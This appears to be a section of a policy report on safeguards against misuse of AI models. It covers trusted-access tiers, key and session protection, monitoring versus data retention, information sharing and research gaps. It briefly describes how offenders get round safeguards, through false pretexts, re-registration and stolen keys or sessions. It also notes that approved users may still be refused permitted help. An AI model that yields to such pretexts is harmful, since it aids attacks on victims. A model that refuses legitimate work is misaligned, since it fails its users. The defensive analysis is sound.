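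OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published software flaw to illustrate three levels of access. When an ordinary user asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the system flagged or declined the request. For an approved defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live system. OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and deploying malware at this level. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised and authorised work, wrote the demonstration and tried it on a live system.

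Anthropic also has three tiers of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for the lowest, and the company and the US government jointly review every organisation that applies for the highest. Anthropic considers whether somebody could pass the access on or be forced to hand it over, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police. Those criteria fit the documented misuse fairly well, since several of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved consultants and contractors working for security agencies.

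Trusted access could have stopped the attackers who told Gemini they were students or contestants. A company that offers it can refuse the riskier requests by default and still serve professionals who identify themselves. But it burdens legitimate users who lack the right documents. A student in a real contest may have no employer to vouch for him, and Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still be refused help with permitted work. Both programmes are for cybersecurity, so they don't help a virologist whose research a biological classifier blocks.

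There is little evidence yet of how much misuse these checks prevent. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but gave no figures on rejected applicants or members caught misusing their access. OpenAI does not expect the checks to stop all misuse. The biology relay platform's operator registered new identities. Passing an identity check also doesn't prove good intentions. The undergraduate in Changsha who was interviewing for a hacking job might have passed one if he had lived in a country that Anthropic serves.

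### Protecting customers' keys

Trusted access makes account theft more attractive, because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its looser restrictions, so the companies have tightened login rules for members. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Unlike a password, a passkey can't be typed into a fake website.

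API keys are harder to protect because software has to use them without a person present. Anthropic makes the keys expire every seven days for members of its lowest tier, who must stop using them after 15 December 2026. The recommended replacement lets a customer's software prove where it is running and receive a temporary credential, so there is no permanent secret to steal.

Making AI keys expire after seven days would have hindered the attackers in some of the recorded cases. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. With weekly expiry, they would have needed at least two replacements, though thieves who still have access to a company's systems may find the new key where they found the old one. GTG-50029 collected keys that developers had left in public software, and most of those would have stopped working before the month-long campaign ended.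 But Anthropic's rule covers only members of the programme, and the keys in these cases were stolen from a much wider range of customers.

Passkeys don't protect someone who has already logged in. Malware can copy the session token, a small file that keeps a browser signed in, and the thief can then skip the login. This doesn't require any weakness in an AI model. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined data that criminals had released from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and found thousands of valid session tokens, though Okta sells login security and so has an interest in the problem. Shorter sessions would limit the damage, but everyone would have to log in more often.

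### The cost to privacy

Stateful monitoring requires storing conversations. Many businesses object to this, including banks, law firms and hospitals with legal duties of confidentiality. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026 and soon dropped it because of these objections. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. A company that requires retention may lose customers to one that doesn't.

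Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can keep their records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

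This seems a good solution when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know and can cancel the key. It is much worse when the customer is the offender, as with the biology platform. An alert sent only to that platform's operator would have told him which requests to disguise. Anthropic could reduce this risk by checking customers carefully before offering them the arrangement. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its announcement whether the system can compare records across customers, which is necessary to catch an attack spread across several companies' accounts.

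Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that the real-time classifiers still apply to their requests. But Anthropic argued that some misuse can be detected only across many requests, so by its own reasoning, the safeguards against misuse by these customers are weaker for now.

The retention rule also covers only Fable and Mythos, while almost all the cases in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It makes sense as a precaution, because a stronger model could do more harm, but it won't help investigators find the next group that misuses an older model through a zero-retention service.

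### Sharing findings between companies

When an offender uses several companies' models, as UNC5673 did, each company sees only part of the activity. If companies share the addresses, payment details and methods they find, they can recognise the same people sooner.

Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic already passes technical details and findings regularly to partners in government and industry. They also contributed results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and are discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a more formal arrangement for sharing information, an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres in other fields pool information that organisations would otherwise hold separately.

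The evidence that sharing information works is mostly individual cases. Anthropic found the Central African radio operation after a tip from outside investigators, and Google may have prevented a large attack by warning a software developer. Anthropic also shared what it knew about the biology platform with other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. It is unclear whether those companies acted on the warning.

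Sharing can also spread mistakes. About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 succeeded. Someone banned by mistake at one company can use another company's model while they appeal, unless every company copies the ban. Sharing details of attackers' servers and malware carries less of this risk than sharing lists of names.

### Controls outside the model

Banks, app stores and websites can often stop misuse without knowing whether AI was involved. This helps when the offender uses an open-weight model or asks only for translations, because AI companies can do little about either.

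**Banks** are in the best position to interrupt fraud, since most victims have to send money. The Date Bait scammers asked for larger and larger payments, a pattern visible in a victim's bank account but not in any one message. A phone call to a colleague on a known number might have stopped the $25 million video-call fraud. Holding suspicious transfers also delays honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers, of which 100 are frauds averaging $10,000. If it holds the riskiest 1% for a day and so prevents half of the frauds, it saves $500,000 and delays 9,950 honest transfers, which is about $50 saved per honest transfer delayed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how urgent the payments are.

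**App stores** can examine what an app promises, which Claude could not do for the dating-app network. User complaints and links between the developer's many apps might have exposed the deception. Stores can also refuse "nudification" apps like the one used in Almendralejo, but developers can offer those apps on ordinary websites instead. Stores that remove apps on suspicion will also sometimes remove an honest developer's app.

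Image hosts can use fingerprint matching to remove copies of known abuse images, whichever tool made them. A new fake of a child has no fingerprint to match until the child or a hotline reports it. On X, the same company owned both the host and the maker of the image generator, so it could have intervened when images were generated or when they were posted.

**Software vendors** can fix the flaws that attackers use, and AI helps them do it. By April 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets rules for reporting flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software whose owners have authorised the search. A patch works against every attacker, including those who use no AI. GTG-10007's search for unknown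 flaws is the strongest argument for this approach, because a vendor that finds and fixes a flaw first prevents attackers from using it.

The evidence for these outside controls is mostly indirect. The recorded cases show where somebody could have stepped in, but not how many offenders would have found another way.

### What researchers can study without company records

Academics can build and attack most of these safeguards using public models and simulated users, but they usually can't find out how the safeguards perform on real customers.

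| Safeguard | What outsiders can study | What requires private records |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful monitoring | Detection of simulated attacks | False alarms among real customers, and attacks the monitor missed |
| Classifiers and probes | Tests on open-weight models and published jailbreaks | How offenders' requests change after a new block |
| Identity checks | Prices of verified accounts on criminal markets | How many banned users return under another name |
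| Key protection | Keys exposed in public software | How long thieves use a key before anyone notices |
| Information sharing | Overlap between published reports | Whether one company's warning led another to act |
| Controls outside the model | Trials of scam warnings with volunteers | Payments, complaints and removals at banks, app stores and hosts |

The gaps in the last column affect published research. Piet and colleagues write that the best test of their detector would use a provider's own traffic, but that privacy restrictions rule this out, so they had to rebuild the history of jailbreaks from archived web pages. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues mixed their attacks with conversations from public datasets, which may differ a lot from what real customers ask.

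No public scheme in 2026 seems to let academics study companies' misuse records. Existing schemes instead give outsiders access to models and safeguards. OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and protections. Anthropic has invited experienced researchers to search for universal jailbreaks for rewards. These arrangements help find weaknesses but don't show which ones offenders use.

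Anthropic's study of the 832 accounts comes closest to an exception. The company published an interactive tool that maps the techniques those users used, with the accounts anonymized. Outsiders can see which techniques are common, but the tool doesn't include the requests, so they can't check how the investigators classified them or test a new detector on them.

Privacy is a serious obstacle to releasing the requests, which may contain victims' names, stolen data or dangerous instructions. But researchers would not always need copies. They could give a company their detector to run on its own records, and the company could publish the error rates. Under Anthropic's arrangement for businesses, one organisation already holds the data while another supplies the detection.
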